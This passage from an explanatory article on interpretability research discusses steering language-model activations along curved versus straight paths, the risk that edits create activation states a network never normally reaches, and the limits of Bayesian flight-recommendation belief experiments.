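The formula also treats the probability of a fitting answer as the belief itself, so it can predict behaviour well even if the model has no separate representation of the persona. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and its effect was no longer regular when the added vector was too large. In some other models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

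### Steering along a curve

Adding a multiple of one vector moves the activations in a straight line, which can cause problems if a network represents different values of a belief along a curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched the distribution. The activations for distributions with different means but the same spread lay along a smooth curve.

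The researchers then tried to change the model's predictions from a distribution centred on 300 to one centred on 500. When they steered in a straight line towards the activations for 700, the mean reached 500, but the distribution became much too wide. When they followed the curve, the spread stayed close to its original value.

The wide distribution may be meaningful. Someone who thought the next number was equally likely to come from a distribution centred on 300 or one centred on 700 would also predict a mean of 500 with a large spread. The model made wide predictions when the numbers in its prompt suddenly switched from one distribution to the other. The straight path may therefore pass through states in which the model is uncertain which of the two distributions applies, though a similar spread in the predictions would not prove this. Either way, a researcher who checked only the mean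 would think that the straight path had produced the intended belief.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested the same idea with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, which formed a loop. Steering along the loop moved the model's answer through the days in order. Steering in a straight line made probability jump between days that aren't next to each other, and sometimes gave unrelated words more probability than any single day.

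For each path, the researchers added up how far the model's output probabilities were from those it produces without steering. The total for weekdays was 0.34 along the loop and 0.93 along a straight line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, following the curve instead of a straight line reduced the total by a factor of 2.8 on average. This advantage is partly built in, because the curve passes through the average activations for each normal answer.

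The reverse test is more convincing. The researchers chose a path through the model's normal output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to lie on the curve. For weekdays, the activations they found matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, with an R² of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

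In all these language tasks, though, the concept the researchers steered was also the answer. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues acknowledge that they changed outputs directly, rather than an intermediate quantity the model uses to work out its answer. Their results show how to edit a belief without creating strange outputs, but unlike the flight experiment, they don't test the step from a belief to a different kind of decision.

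They came closer with a network that predicts the next frame of a video of a car in a valley. They changed the network's representation of the car's position and looked at the predicted frame. Steering the representation along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering it in a straight line produced a blurred car or one whose position was unclear.

### When an edit creates a state that never occurs

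An edit can make a belief appear to matter when it normally doesn't. For example, a network might have two copies of a belief that always agree in normal use. Its output on ordinary prompts depends on only one copy, but it also has a pathway that becomes active when the copies disagree. Editing the unused copy activates this pathway and may change the output.

Makelov and others showed that a patch can work through a dormant pathway, while Wu and others questioned how often this happens in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes this dispute and tests methods for detecting such cases. It adds pathways to real models so that the researchers know which edits give misleading results. The added pathways have no effect on the prompts in its benchmark.

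In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant and colleagues found that many kinds of intervention push activations away from those the network normally produces. Some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. The resulting activations can be harmless if the network processes them as it would normal ones, but misleading if they cross a boundary beyond which the network behaves differently.

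The flight experiment reduces this risk somewhat, because Tsvilodub and colleagues moved the activations towards an average of real ones and checked for a specific new recommendation rather than just any change. A dormant pathway would be unlikely to produce the right flight so often by accident. But an average of 500 activation vectors may not resemble any of them, and the researchers used the same vector at 33 positions where the vectors would normally differ. Their random vector was the right size but may not have pointed in a direction that activates a dormant pathway, so it can't rule one out.

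Unnatural activations can also produce false negatives. An injected vector that doesn't resemble anything the network normally processes may have little effect, even if the network uses the real belief. An edit could also have little effect because it misses some of the places that store the belief. The weak effects in Qwen and in the answer-tuned Gemma therefore don't show that those models make recommendations without using beliefs.

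### From flight recommendations to ordinary language models

The flight results provide little evidence about beliefs in language models that were not tuned for the task. The unmodified Gemma did hardly better than guessing, and probes recovered almost none of the observer's beliefs from it. Bigelow and colleagues and Sarfati and colleagues studied models without such tuning, but on simpler beliefs. The persona experiments had only two possibilities, and the number experiments concerned the distribution of the next number. The curve in the number experiments might represent only this forecast, without any uncertainty about the true mean. None of the main intervention experiments on language models used a model with more than nine billion parameters.

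The flight task is also unusually simple, because its users have fixed preferences about four features and never make mistakes, and every combination of weights is equally common. When Qiu and colleagues tested their models on 500 human users, accuracy fell because people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences. For these users, the Bayes-tuned models did better than the observer, whose assumptions no longer held. In such cases, agreement with the observer would be a poor measure of how well a model reasons.

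Bayesian tuning on flights also improved recommendations in an online shop with real product descriptions, where Gemma's accuracy rose from 54% to 73%. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) gives personalised recommendations as an example of a task that requires this kind of gradual inference. The improvement suggests that the models learned something more general than a rule about flights, but what they learned could be a habit of paying closer attention to earlier choices. Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for beliefs and injected them only in the flight task. The hotel task would be a good place to repeat the experiment, because its correct beliefs can still be calculated and the models were not trained on it.
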